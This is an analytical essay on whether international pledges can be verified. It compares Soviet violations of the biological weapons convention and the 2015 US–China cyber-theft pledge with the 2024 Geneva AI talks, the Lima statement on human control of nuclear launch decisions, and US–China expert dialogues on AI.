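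The convention defines biological weapons by their purpose. A laboratory may grow anthrax to test a vaccine but not to fill a bomb. New techniques can't make this rule obsolete, but a fermenter full of anthrax is little evidence of a violation until someone establishes what it is for. The Soviet Union would not accept on-site inspection until the second half of the 1980s. A country that suspected cheating could ask the UN Security Council to investigate, but the Soviet Union had a veto there. The United States had less reason than usual to insist on stronger verification, because it thought biological weapons had little military use and had already renounced its own before the treaty.

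The Soviet promise was false when Moscow made it. At the end of 1971, a few months before the signing, the Central Committee under Leonid Brezhnev approved a huge expansion of the Soviet biological weapons programme. A government deciding whether to believe a rival has to allow for such deceit as well as for commitment problems.

Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, traces the expansion partly to a scientist's search for funding. In the late 1960s the old programme was producing so little that, according to one of its scientists, the military command considered closing it. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a brilliant and well-connected chemist, wanted to rebuild Soviet biology after the state had suppressed genetics for decades. He seems to have persuaded the leadership that the Americans would use genetic engineering to make new weapons. In a quotation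 that may be apocryphal, he said the Central Committee would not pay for ten medicines, but "offer one weapon and you'll get full support". But most of the former weapons scientists whom Zilinskas and Leitenberg interviewed named Ovchinnikov as the man who won the programme its backing.

Much of the new work went to Biopreparat, an organisation that the Soviet government set up in the early 1970s as a civilian cover. Biopreparat and the laboratories of three ministries together had 40 to 50 research, development and production sites. Seven or eight plants were kept ready to make thousands of tons of agents within a year if a major war approached. By 1990 Soviet scientists had tested 13 agents and the means to deliver them, although the stockpile held only natural strains. The bombs and sprayers could not reach the continental United States outside Alaska, so Europe and China were more likely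 targets. The Soviet Union kept the programme more secret than its nuclear one because nuclear weapons, unlike biological weapons, were legal.

### What Soviet officials believed about the Americans

The former Biopreparat scientists all remembered the KGB telling them in briefings that the United States was still developing biological weapons and that the Soviet Union had to do the same. Some took this for crude patriotic propaganda. Military planners, who had few other sources, may well have believed it.

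The supposed American programme was also hard to disprove. In August 1972 the Soviet health minister, Boris Petrovsky, toured former weapons buildings that the United States was converting into cancer laboratories, and complained that the visit was superficial. Soviet officials suspected that the work had moved to universities and private companies, which a tour of an old army site would not reveal. Soviet generals could also point to American publications, including a 1970 article in a US Army journal about weapons that would harm only some ethnic groups. In the Soviet Union such an article would almost always have meant official approval, and Zilinskas thinks the generals probably read it that way.

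The FBI and the Army made matters worse by feeding Soviet intelligence false information about American chemical and biological research from 1965. After Nixon's announcement, they used a double agent to report that the United States was secretly continuing its offensive programme. The CIA and the National Security Council found out only in early 1971, and the messages stopped by mid-year. In *Polyakov's Run*, Garthoff (2000) asked whether the deceivers had been a little too clever.

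It is uncertain how much the deception mattered. In their 2012 book, which the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* summarises, Leitenberg and Zilinskas called it "a horrendous mistake" that may have reinforced an existing Soviet belief in a hidden American programme. Two years later Leitenberg told Congress that it had not affected the Soviet decision to violate the treaty. He relied on interviews with former officials and scientists, and pointed out that the Central Committee papers he had obtained contain no reference to it. But those papers begin in 1986, some fifteen years after the decision, and the false reports arrived while the leadership was making it. On the other hand, Soviet intelligence never found a possible site for the American work, and Zilinskas is confident that top KGB officials knew the programme had ended. Sincere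 suspicion was probably more common in the laboratories and among the planners than at the head of the KGB.

Nixon's decision to give up biological weapons did little to prove American intentions, even though reporters watched the disposal, because the United States had just said it did not need the weapons.

### Defectors, denials and visits

An accidental release of anthrax at Sverdlovsk in 1979 alerted Western governments, and by the mid-1980s Britain and the United States had considerable intelligence about the programme. But their leaders paid little attention until Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in October 1989. According to the Federation of American Scientists, he revealed that the programme was ten times larger than British or American agencies had estimated. Zilinskas writes in an earlier article that many outsiders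 first heard of the programme in 1994, when a British newspaper named Pasechnik and told his story.

Between May 1990 and July 1991, President George H. W. Bush, Margaret Thatcher and other senior American and British figures privately pressed Mikhail Gorbachev and his foreign minister about the Soviet biological weapons programme as many as fifteen times. Gorbachev denied that the programme existed, but Politburo papers show that he knew about it. The documents in the National Security Archive's *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (2010) record the Soviet leadership debating the cover-up. Britain and the United States could not respond by dropping their own restraint, since they did not want biological weapons again. They also needed Gorbachev's cooperation on too many other matters to punish him.

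Gorbachev did invite foreign experts to see Biopreparat. Kelly (2002), a British microbiologist who took part in all the visits, describes them in *The Trilateral Agreement*. Long negotiations over the terms gave the hosts time to clean up. In January 1991 a British–American team toured four institutes. At Obolensk, officials kept the visitors out of the plague laboratories on the pretext of quarantine. At Koltsovo, technical staff admitted working on smallpox, but their superiors contradicted them. At Pasechnik's former institute, the hosts said the milling machines were for grinding salt.

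Moscow demanded visits in return, and that December a Soviet team went to four American sites. It saw derelict bunkers and filling lines from before 1969, and claimed that the United States was keeping a mothballed capability. Kelly considers this an obvious attempt to match the Western accusations. He is probably right about the officials who made the claim, though after two decades of KGB briefings some members of the team may have believed it.

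In 1992, under American pressure, Russia's new president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted that Russia had inherited an offensive programme that breached the treaty. He promised to abolish it and dismiss the officers who ran it, but they kept their posts. After more defections, the three governments agreed in September 1992 on further visits. British and American teams visited three new sites and returned to Obolensk in October 1993 and January 1994. At the new sites they found signs of weapons work since 1975, such as large production lines in hardened buildings and chambers for testing aerosols. They could enter neighbouring facilities only by giving up another site on their list. Russia never opened its military laboratories, and Kelly considered Biopreparat only the edge of the programme.

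During the return visits to America, Russian inspectors asked to see two sites belonging to the drug company Pfizer, which feared for its commercial secrets and let them in only after Vice-President Al Gore intervened. From 1995 to 2001 the treaty's members negotiated a protocol that would have added verification. The United States, which had no biological weapons to hide, rejected the draft in July 2001, and Kelly counts the drug industry's reaction to the Russian visits among the reasons.

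The talks with Russia lapsed in 1996, when a letter from the Russian foreign minister to his American counterpart went unanswered. Kelly mainly blames Russia's refusal to account fully for its past work or open its military sites, but he also thinks none of the three governments had the resolve to continue. Senior Russian officials have since again claimed that the Soviet programme was defensive. The convention still has no inspections, and Dando and Whitby (2025) thought it was unlikely to be strengthened quickly.

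Outsiders don't know whether the military work ever ended. In 2002 Kelly compared Russia with Iraq, which had also denied everything until a defector talked, and had then admitted only part of the truth. He called it "remotely possible" that both countries had really stopped. Iraq was later found to have stopped. Evasiveness about past violations is therefore weak evidence of present ones, though it is understandable that an inspector who had just heard about the salt would think otherwise.

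### The Obama–Xi pledge

The United States complained that Chinese hackers were stealing trade secrets to help Chinese companies. In February 2013 Mandiant, an American security firm, attributed years of such theft to Unit 61398 of the Chinese military. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman called the accusations irresponsible and unprofessional. In May of that year, Edward Snowden leaked documents about American intelligence operations, which gave Beijing a complaint of its own. A year later the state-run Global Times wrote that the leaks had demonstrated American "hypocrisy and arrogance" in cyberspace.

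The United States began to back its complaint with criminal charges and threats of sanctions. Prosecutors indicted five Chinese officers for hacking in May 2014, the first such charges against employees of a foreign government. In April 2015 Obama authorised sanctions for serious hacking, and by the end of that summer newspapers reported that his administration had begun preparing sanctions against Chinese companies and individuals. On 16 September Obama said that his government viewed the alleged theft as "an act of aggression that has to stop", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Chinese President Xi’s September 2015 State Visit*. Nine days later he and Xi announced their agreement in Washington. Obama threatened sanctions again as he announced it, according to Spetalnick and Martina (2015) in *Obama announces 'understanding' with China's Xi on cyber theft but remains wary*.

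Each government promised not to "conduct or knowingly support" the theft of intellectual property by hacking "with the intent of providing competitive advantages to companies or commercial sectors". They also agreed to respond promptly to each other's requests for information and assistance, and to hold follow-up talks between senior officials. The pledge did not cover spying for national security. Beijing could reasonably see that exception as self-serving on Washington's part, because much of the American surveillance that Snowden had revealed fell under it.

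Suppose a hacker working from China copies navigation software from an American company. The software could help an air force, a commercial manufacturer or both, and the victim cannot tell which without seeing how it is used. The hacker may be a soldier, a contractor, a patriotic amateur or a criminal, so it is also unclear whether the Chinese government "knowingly" supported the theft. Kimmel calls the agreement "short-lived and unenforceable" and says neither government trusts the other to judge intent. The biological treaty had a similar problem, although in that case inspectors could at least ask what the milling machines were for.

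### What happened to the break-ins

The best public count comes from *Redline Drawn* (2016), a study by FireEye, which by then owned Mandiant. Its analysts reviewed 72 groups they suspected of operating from China or otherwise serving Chinese state interests. They drew on the company's investigations of break-ins and its monitoring of customers' networks, and counted a compromise whenever a group entered a victim's network remotely. From early 2013 to mid-2016 they found 262 compromises, 182 in American organisations' networks and 80 elsewhere.

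The decline in Chinese economic cyber-espionage against the US began in mid-2014, more than a year before the pledge. Reuters' *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016) put the decline at 90 per cent over two years, a figure that FireEye's own text does not give. NDTV's version of the story, *Chinese Economic Cyber Espionage Plummets in the US*, placed the most dramatic drop in the summer of 2015, before the summit. Private security executives and government advisers told Reuters that China appeared to be keeping its word.

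The break-ins continued, however. Between September 2015 and June 2016, 13 groups entered the networks of companies in the United States, Europe and Japan. As late as March 2016, hackers at one American technology company were collecting data about navigational software, probably to steal it. Three groups broke into four firms connected with semiconductors, but FireEye saw no theft there. Another group prepared to steal files from a European consultancy. The files concerned technology used in American military projects, so China could have defended the operation as ordinary espionage.

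FireEye offered several explanations for the decline. Xi was centralising the armed forces' hacking units, and his campaign against corruption discouraged officers from using state resources for private business. Public exposure had embarrassed Beijing, and the indictments and threatened sanctions had made the consequences of being caught more serious. In Dark Reading's *China Still Successfully Hacking US, But Less*, FireEye analyst Jordan Berry attributed the decline to "a confluence of events". Kevin Mandia, FireEye's new chief executive, emphasised the embarrassment of the 2013 report and the indictments that followed. He was not a neutral judge, having founded the firm that wrote the report, but the timing supports his account, since the decline started around the time of the indictments.

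The pledge can't have caused a decline that was mostly over when the leaders announced it. The negotiations leading up to it might have contributed, since Beijing had reason to avoid an incident before Xi's visit. Hackers may also have become harder to catch. FireEye could count only what it detected, and one group replaced many of its tools after a report exposed them. FireEye described the remaining activity as less voluminous but more focused, as one would expect if Xi's reforms were turning semi-independent hackers into a more disciplined service. That change would have reduced the count even if the government had never meant to keep the promise.

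In August 2017 the Trump administration opened an investigation into how China acquired foreign technology. The Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR) published its findings in March 2018 and an update that November. Asia Times quoted its conclusion that China "continues its policy and practice" of breaking into American firms for commercial secrets, despite the 2015 agreement. That wording suggests the break-ins had never stopped, although FireEye's figures suggest they had at least declined. USTR was making a case for tariffs, so it had a motive to make China's record look as bad as possible. But FireEye had also seen break-ins continue after the pledge, so the accusation had some basis.

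China's commerce ministry called the investigation "irresponsible" and "not objective", and the government denied any role in the attacks. Tax Notes' *China’s Unfair Trade Practices Continue, U.S. Finds* reported American complaints that Beijing largely denied there was any problem with its policies. Because China had always said it did not steal, it could promise not to steal without admitting anything, and could later deny breaking the promise in much the same words. Washington could not easily settle the argument in public, either. *China-U.S. Agreement on Cyber-Theft for Commercial Gain*, a note by the law firm Akin Gump, pointed out that the US government might prefer not to document its proof because doing so could compromise intelligence, which means the transparency–security trade-off affects accusers as well as suspects.

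### Where the evidence of cheating lies

A hacker leaves evidence in the victim's own network, where the victim can investigate without asking permission, while evidence of a weapons laboratory stays inside the country that is cheating. FireEye could therefore report break-ins within weeks or months of the pledge, but the West needed an insider to understand Biopreparat. Early detection of the break-ins did not settle much, because the dispute moved from whether they had happened to who had ordered them and why.

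A temporary improvement was worth more in the cyber case, because a company that kept its designs secret in 2016 benefited even if thieves returned in 2018. The United States also gave up little for the pledge, since it only held back sanctions that it could threaten again later. China avoided those sanctions during a state visit without giving up anything it had admitted doing. The agreement failed to end the theft, but American policy had some success if the aim was to reduce theft for a while with few concessions. The threat of sanctions deserves more credit for that reduction than the text of the agreement.

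The biological convention is harder to call even a partial success in the Soviet case. The later visits led to the destruction of some equipment at Obolensk and perhaps helped move other Biopreparat plants to civilian work, but Kelly thought Russia's economic troubles caused some of the conversion. Western aid for that conversion opened more civilian sites to outsiders. The United States had given up its own biological weapons before it signed, so the Soviet deception did not trick it into disarming, but it did give American and European officials a lasting reason to doubt Moscow's word.

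A pledge about AI could be of either kind. If two governments promise not to use AI agents to attack each other's power grids, or not to steal each other's models, the victim may find evidence of a violation at home. American companies already accuse Chinese ones of distillation based on their own records. If the governments promise not to develop a dangerous kind of model, the evidence will be in the other country's data centres, as evidence of the Soviet weapons programme was in Biopreparat's laboratories. Large computing sites may be easier to spot than fermenters, but satellite photographs do not show what a model is being trained to do. Researchers are working on technical ways to check how the sites' owners use them.

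Both kinds of promise would probably depend on judging purpose. A model that finds flaws in software can help defenders repair them or attackers exploit them, just as a stock of anthrax can be used to make a vaccine or a bomb. A promise not to develop AI for attack would therefore have the same weakness as the 2015 text. Governments could avoid some of this problem by promising not to do particular things, whatever the reason, but each would then have to give up some uses it considers legitimate.

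Private American AI laboratories have at least as much to protect as Pfizer did, and would probably resist Chinese visitors as hard. Governments could also blame a violation on a company and deny having knowingly supported it. And since so much of the work would take place in private companies, each government could suspect the other of hiding a forbidden project there, as Soviet officials suspected the United States of doing after Nixon closed the army's laboratories.

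Insiders may be a better source of evidence in AI than they were in Soviet biology. Biopreparat's scientists lived in a closed country, yet one of them eventually left. AI researchers travel and change employers more freely, at least in the United States, so a large project might not stay secret for fourteen years. But hiding a forbidden AI project for even one year might give a government a lead that it would keep after the project was exposed. Soviet germ weapons, by contrast, never gave Moscow a decisive advantage, partly because they could not reach most of America.

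## The Geneva talks of May 2024 and the nuclear pledge that followed

American and Chinese officials held their first government talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. They agreed on almost nothing, and some of the Americans left believing that the Chinese did not want to discuss safety. Yet six months later, in Lima, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping both affirmed that humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Evidence that either side had broken this promise would lie inside its nuclear command system, which outsiders would find even harder to inspect than the laboratories of Biopreparat, the Soviet bioweapons program.

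### Two versions of the agenda

The talks originated in November 2023, when the two presidents met at Woodside, near San Francisco, and agreed that government experts should meet to discuss the risks of advanced AI. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, recalled in PBS's *Fmr. National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan on China* (2026) that he and his Chinese counterpart had prepared the proposal together. The Los Angeles Times, which spoke to four people who later attended the Geneva talks, reported that Xi and his foreign minister seemed serious about wanting a channel for emergencies.

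Just before the talks, the two governments described them differently. The White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024) announced an exchange of views on how each government understood and addressed the risks of advanced AI systems. In Nextgov's *US, China to meet on AI risks* (2024), a senior American official said the talks would focus on risk and safety and that Washington was not seeking any particular result. Xinhua's *China, U.S. to hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024) listed the technological risks of AI, global governance and "other issues of respective concern", and said both sides had agreed to this list. The last item was broad enough to cover export controls, so if Xinhua described the agreement correctly, the Chinese delegation was entitled to raise them.

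### Seven hours in a hotel

About nine officials from each side talked for seven hours, according to The Japan Times. Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department led the American delegation, which included officials from the Commerce Department, the agency that runs the chip controls. Yang Tao, the head of the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese delegation.

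People who spoke to the Los Angeles Times said the Americans arrived with high hopes. The Chinese dismissed their concerns about runaway AI as academic and soon turned the conversation to export controls.

The White House called the Geneva talks "candid and constructive" the next day, and said the United States had raised concerns about the misuse of AI, "including by the PRC". The Chinese foreign ministry called them in-depth, professional and constructive. Its summary, translated in full by the newsletter Geopolitechs, also recorded China's wish for the United Nations to lead the global governance of AI and its "stern stance" on American restrictions. Keaten and Chan (2024) noted in *In first AI dialogue, U.S. cites ‘misuse’ of AI by China* that Washington did not explain what kind of misuse it meant. In an account published in Geopolitechs, a Chinese expert guessed that it meant surveillance,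 disinformation and human rights, and thought American officials needed to mention them because an election was coming. If that guess is right, the Americans also raised a grievance that had little to do with advanced models getting out of control.

Chinese writers were mostly more positive about the meeting. The expert in Geopolitechs called it a "dialogue for the sake of dialogue", but had expected no results and thought it a success that the two governments could discuss the subject calmly. Sun (2026), in *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation*, credited it with making AI a standing item in talks between the governments. Global Times' *China, US engage in in-depth, professional and constructive exchanges on AI* (2024) was more critical and cited experts who thought American "hegemony" was undermining cooperation. Sullivan himself wrote in *China and America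 must get serious about AI Risk* (2026) that the session had produced no significant results but had identified critical risks that needed more work.

Official summaries are usually polite, so the word "constructive" is weak evidence that the talks went well. But most of the harsher American accounts date from 2026, when former officials were taking sides in Washington's debate over whether to try again. The United States had said in advance that it wanted no particular result, so the lack of one was not a failure by its own standard. The Americans were disappointed because the two sides had barely discussed the same subject.

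### Why the Chinese delegation talked about chips

Chris McGuire, who led policy on AI and China at Biden's National Security Council, argues in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* that Beijing acted in bad faith. He says it sees safety dialogues as a way to obtain the technology it needs to catch up, and that Geneva put this "on full display", because the Americans sent technical experts to explain the greatest shared risks while the Chinese sent diplomats to complain about chip controls. He also connects the meeting to China's long refusal to accept serious arms control. Leading Chinese military strategists have described arms control as a struggle in which great powers protect their advantages, and have argued that the Soviet Union declined partly because it made concessions to the United States.

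The strategists' writings are good evidence that Beijing distrusts negotiated limits, but weaker evidence about whether it was trying to exploit the talks. Complaining about chip controls is not stealing technology, and the complaint achieved nothing. The United States rejected any trade of chips for safety commitments in 2024, according to *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (Singer, 2026). Nobody has shown that the Geneva talks left the United States worse off.

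China may well have wanted other things from the talks. Before they began, Tong Zhao of the Carnegie Endowment told the South China Morning Post (2024) that Beijing joined international discussions of AI to gain insight and influence, and to look like a responsible power. Americans have similar motives. Daniel Remler led AI policy at the State Department and took part in the Geneva talks. He and a colleague later argued for more talks, writing that if China withdraws or grandstands, "Washington looks responsible while Beijing looks recalcitrant" (Stokes and Remler, 2026).

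Sullivan explains Chinese behaviour by fear. He told the Los Angeles Times that Chinese officials naturally see any American initiative to limit a capability as "a trap". They had some reason to. *Jake Sullivan on Keeping Ahead of China* (2026), an interview in The Wire China, quotes his 2022 remark that the United States must keep "as large a lead as possible" in certain technologies, and his administration's chip controls were meant to preserve that lead. When the same administration proposed talks about the dangers of the most advanced models, a Chinese official could easily suspect that more limits were coming. Sullivan saw no contradiction between competing hard and managing the risks of competing. But it would have been odd if the Chinese had not raised the chip controls during seven hours of talks about advanced models, since the restricted chips are needed to train them.

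McGuire says that Beijing had long sought a safety dialogue, which seems to conflict with Sullivan's account of a trap. Both could be right, because a government may want the contact and prestige of talks while fearing any limits that result.

The two delegations may also have meant different things by safety. Axios' *U.S. kicks off AI safety talks with China* (2024) reported the day before the talks that the two countries had not yet agreed on what safe use of AI means. The Chinese expert in Geopolitechs had noticed the same thing at meetings of academics and think tanks. The Americans wanted to know whether China took seriously catastrophic risks such as AI helping someone make biological weapons, while most of the Chinese were more concerned about China's right to develop AI. Some thought that China was already ahead on regulation, and to them the United States was lecturing a country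 with stronger rules than its own. Chinese companies had to label AI-generated content, train on lawful data and undergo safety evaluations. The United States had no such law from Congress and relied on companies' voluntary commitments and an executive order that might not outlast the next election.

Sullivan, too, thinks the difference was real. He believes Chinese officials were less convinced than Americans that AI would soon match human abilities across the board, so losing control of it seemed abstract to them. Remler doubts this. He told the Los Angeles Times that Chinese technologists follow American AI closely, and that China is behind because it lacks compute, not because it chose a different goal. He is probably right about the technologists, but they did not staff Yang Tao's department. *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) describes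 an "expertise-authority gap" in both countries, where companies and universities know most about the risks and governments hold the power to act on them. So officials in Beijing could have found runaway AI far-fetched while engineers in Hangzhou or Shanghai did not.

Other accounts blame the choice of delegates. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) argues that the talks veered into politics and trade because American technical experts faced Chinese foreign policy officials. But by Washington's own account, the Chinese delegation also included officials from the ministries of science and of industry, the economic planning agency and the internet regulator, so the usual complaint that China sent only diplomats is too simple. Nobody has published these officials' names or backgrounds, and they may not have known much about advanced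 models, but their agencies deal with the technology.

China's choice of department to lead the talks is more telling. The expert in Geopolitechs pointed out that Beijing put the foreign ministry's North America department in charge instead of its arms control department, which negotiates on global AI governance. The expert inferred that China saw the dialogue mainly as a way to steady relations with the United States, much as it had used talks on climate change. If so, complaining about export controls fit the purpose of the talks, because the controls were among the worst irritants in the relationship. RSIS (2024), a school of international studies in Singapore, likewise thought it impossible to separate talks on AI completely from the rest of the relationship.

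Washington may be partly to blame. In Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), Ryan Hass, a former American official who directs the China centre at the Brookings Institution, calls the Geneva meeting "shambolic" and "diplomatically unprepared". He says the two sides arrived with different expectations of the agenda and of what they would achieve. The two notices issued before the meeting support his point about the agenda. Settling an agenda is ordinary diplomatic work, and the two governments had six months to do it.

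### What would tell these explanations apart

The explanations are hard to test because each could account for the same choice of delegates. A government acting in bad faith might deliberately send people who can't discuss the substance, but a government that sincerely thought the American concerns were far-fetched might send the same people because it saw no need for anyone else.

The most useful evidence would be the records of how the two sides prepared. If the Chinese had accepted an American agenda that left out export controls, their raising the controls in Geneva would look like a breach of faith. If the Chinese had insisted on including "other issues of respective concern" and the Americans had agreed, the surprise was Washington's own fault. Notes of the meeting would also show whether the Chinese merely protested about the chip controls or offered safety measures on condition that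 Washington relax them. While a protest would fit any of the explanations, an offer would support McGuire's view that Beijing wanted to use safety to obtain technology. It would also show that Beijing was willing to give something in return.

China's conduct at home is easier to observe. If its officials had only been feigning indifference to runaway AI, one might expect state-backed laboratories to have been working hard on the problem before the Geneva talks. Singer says much of China's investment in this work came afterwards. He cites the Shanghai AI Lab, which has since developed its own tests for extreme risks. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, found the results similar to his company's. In July 2026 Xi told a conference in Shanghai that AI must always remain under human control. It looks more likely that Chinese officials changed their minds than that they stopped pretending, though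 a government can also adopt the language of safety because it has become useful.

A second meeting, with a settled agenda and comparable experts on both sides, would have been the best test of whether poor preparation was the problem. If the Chinese had still talked mainly about chips, poor preparation would no longer have been a good explanation. The two governments had agreed to hold a second round, according to the title of an earlier article listed in Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, but it never took place. On the public evidence, different priorities and poor preparation are enough to explain what happened in Geneva. Bad faith is still possible, but it would explain little more.

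### How the Lima statement came about

Biden and Xi met for the last time as presidents on 16 November 2024, on the sidelines of an Asia-Pacific summit in Lima. According to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden’s Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024), they affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The English version of *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024), from China’s Ministry of Foreign Affairs, has the same wording. The two governments had evidently negotiated the sentence with care, but they published it in separate summaries and signed no agreement.

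The day before the Geneva talks, Table.Media's *AI dialogue* (2024) reported that Washington was urging China to join a declaration on AI and nuclear weapons. The Japan Times reported that officials from both sides had stressed their wish to prevent a nuclear war set off by a computer. Even so, Sullivan says it took about a year to persuade Beijing to accept what he calls "the lowest of low hanging fruit". He says it took that long because Chinese officials were sceptical of American proposals to reduce risk in general, and because Russia had opposed similar language in international bodies, so an agreement with Washington would put some distance between Beijing and Moscow.

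China had also recently declined to sign a declaration on military AI at a conference in Seoul. In the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024), a reporter in Lima asked Sullivan what had changed. He refused to speak for the Chinese and said only that the two sides had not had this agreement at Woodside and now did. He also distinguished arms control, which concerns how many weapons a country has and where it deploys them, from risk reduction, which covers ways to avoid mistakes and miscalculation. That distinction probably helped. China has fewer nuclear weapons than the United States (about 500 warheads against 3,708, in a January 2024 estimate cited by RSIS) and refuses to discuss their number, but a promise about who decides to fire does not stop it from building more warheads or preserve the American lead. Chatham House's *Xi and Trump won’t discuss China’s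 growing nuclear arsenal* (2026) still argued that Xi and Trump could usefully discuss how AI might cause nuclear escalation.

Beijing got no relief from export controls in return, at least publicly. At the same meeting, Xi complained that the United States was using national security as a pretext to contain other countries, and Biden defended the controls. The apparent lack of a concession counts against the strongest version of the bad-faith argument, that China discusses AI safety only to get technology. McGuire could fairly answer that the pledge does not prove much, because Beijing gave up little by making it.

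### A promise that nobody can check

The pledge does not define "human control", and "the decision to use nuclear weapons" is only the last step in a long process. AI could interpret radar signals, estimate whether an attack is under way, rank the possible responses and choose targets, all without breaking the pledge. The Los Angeles Times described the leaders as having agreed to keep AI out of nuclear command and control, but they promised much less. If an AI system mistook a flock of birds for missiles and gave a president four minutes to respond, a human would still make the decision, but the mistake might start a war.

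Checking even the narrow promise would mean inspecting the software and procedures through which a leader orders a nuclear strike. These are among a nuclear power's most important secrets, because an enemy who understood the system might be able to block or forge the order. The transparency–security trade-off is therefore especially severe. An inspection would also prove little. A government could install an automatic mode and leave it switched off until a crisis, or order an officer in the chain to approve whatever the machine recommended, and there might be no clear evidence of the violation until a launch.

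Both governments nevertheless have good reasons to keep the promise. A leader who lets a machine decide whether to launch gives up control over the country's most destructive weapons, and Xi is no more likely to want that than an American president. A mistaken launch could also bring nuclear retaliation. These reasons hold even if the other side cheats, because a rival's automated arsenal would not make it safer to automate one's own. In the game of restraint and racing, the 2/3 threshold for trust would disappear, because each government would do better to restrain itself whatever it expected from its rival. MacCarthy and Schonander make a similar point when they say the governments negotiated the timing and setting of the announcement rather than the policy. GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes* reported that Washington had imposed a related ban on itself the month before the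 announcement, and Sullivan told reporters in Lima that he saw no imminent risk of anyone handing nuclear weapons to AI.

The reasons for keeping nuclear decisions under human control could weaken. If a state feared that a surprise attack could kill its leaders before they responded, it might be tempted to let a machine retaliate. China has the smaller arsenal, and the United States is planning a large missile defence system, Golden Dome, which could stop some of the Chinese missiles that survived an American first strike. Chinese planners might therefore come to feel this temptation more strongly than American ones. But building more missiles, as China is reportedly doing, is a less dangerous response to the same fear.

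If both sides would have kept humans in charge anyway, China's restraint required no sacrifice, and the pledge is a poor signal of good intentions. But it may have revealed that Beijing was willing to risk annoying Russia by making a joint statement with the Americans, even for a president with two months left in office. The risk was small, but Beijing had apparently been unwilling to take it a year earlier.

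### First step or special case

Sullivan called the pledge "a breaking of the seal", because it showed that the two countries could act together on AI. In Lima he said that one has to start somewhere with basic principles and build from there. The newsletter AI Safety China, in *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, credits the Geneva meeting with producing the pledge. That probably overstates Geneva's role, because Sullivan dates the start of the negotiations to Woodside and the Americans were already pressing the idea before the delegations met. The talks may have helped by showing that both sides already accepted the danger of nuclear war.

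McGuire considers the pledge sensible and important, but not a template for other agreements. He argues that agreements on AI safety would probably restrict how China develops AI, which Beijing is far less likely to accept while it is trying to catch up. He thinks nuclear weapons are probably "a class of one" even among military uses of AI, because there is no other capability where both governments would willingly give up AI's advantages.

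The Lima text offers some support for this. In the sentence after the nuclear pledge, the leaders turned to military AI in general and said only that their countries should consider the risks and develop it in a prudent and responsible manner, which any army could claim to be doing already. They promised nothing specific about uses of AI that might help win a battle.

MacCarthy and Schonander think the pledge could be a model because neither side made its restraint conditional on the other's. They want the two governments to exchange information about testing and safeguards, and to express any understandings as parallel declarations about things each already has reason to do. According to AI Safety China, Sun Chenghao, a scholar at Tsinghua University in Beijing, wants to extend the pledge to other nuclear powers, including Britain, France and Russia, and to develop more detailed ways of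 assessing and controlling the risks. He regards a total ban on AI in nuclear command systems as unrealistic, so the two countries would have to agree on which uses are unacceptable.

These positions are surprisingly compatible. McGuire is right that the Lima pledge is weak evidence about promises that a government would gain from breaking, and those are the promises that would slow a race. But there may be more cases like the nuclear one than he allows. He accepts that both countries want to stop terrorists from using AI to build biological weapons, and each would have reason to keep its own dangerous models away from terrorists even if its rival were careless. A similar declaration on biological weapons could therefore survive without inspectors. Sun's more detailed rules would be harder to sustain. A ban on AI in early warning, for instance, might make a country slower to recognise a real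 attack, so each government would want to know whether the other was obeying the ban.

### Two years without talks

A reporter in Lima asked Sullivan whether he had any assurance that President-elect Donald Trump would carry out the pledge or anything else the leaders had discussed. "No, obviously not," he replied, adding that the new administration would make its own decisions. During the transition he advised Trump's team to continue the dialogue, but they favoured a more hands-off approach to AI and, in his words, "didn't seem particularly interested". Geopolitechs likewise found Washington lukewarm, and said most of the bargaining over AI concerned chips and compute. As late as May 2026, Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, told the Los Angeles Times that almost no American policymakers supported formal talks with China on governing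 AI, and that they saw AI as a winner-take-all race.

The pledge did not depend on further meetings, and neither government renounced it. But the official contacts that might have clarified what it covered lapsed while AI improved rapidly. Interest in talks revived in the spring of 2026, when Mythos, a new Anthropic model unusually good at finding ways to break into computer systems, alarmed officials in both capitals. Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing that May to start a new government dialogue. When Xiao, deputy director of a security studies centre at Tsinghua, wrote about the plan in early September, the two governments had still not held official talks on AI since the Geneva talks.

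## Expert meetings and joint safety research

Official talks lapsed after Geneva, but American and Chinese experts kept meeting in what diplomats call Track II talks. These bring together academics, former officials and other experts, none of whom has authority to negotiate. Some participants also want the two countries' researchers to work together on AI safety. Both activities attract suspicion. American officials allege that China sends spies to the meetings, and a technique that makes a rival's model safer may also make it more powerful.

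### Who meets, and what they produce

According to China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026), a prize essay by Yaqi Li, the most durable series of meetings is a dialogue on AI and national security between the Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University in Beijing. It began in October 2019 and has held twelve rounds, continuing through the pandemic and a crisis over Taiwan. Two private foundations pay for it, so neither government can end it by cutting its funding. Beijing could still end it by telling Tsinghua not to take part, so Chinese leaders presumably see some value in it.

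A speaker at a Brookings (2025) event recalled that the participants soon found that, without shared definitions, they could not tell precisely what the other side meant. They wrote a glossary that sets American and Chinese definitions of AI terms side by side, published it in August 2024 and updated it in January 2026. The glossary commits neither side to anything, but it was probably useful, because the official delegations in Geneva had meant different things by "safety".

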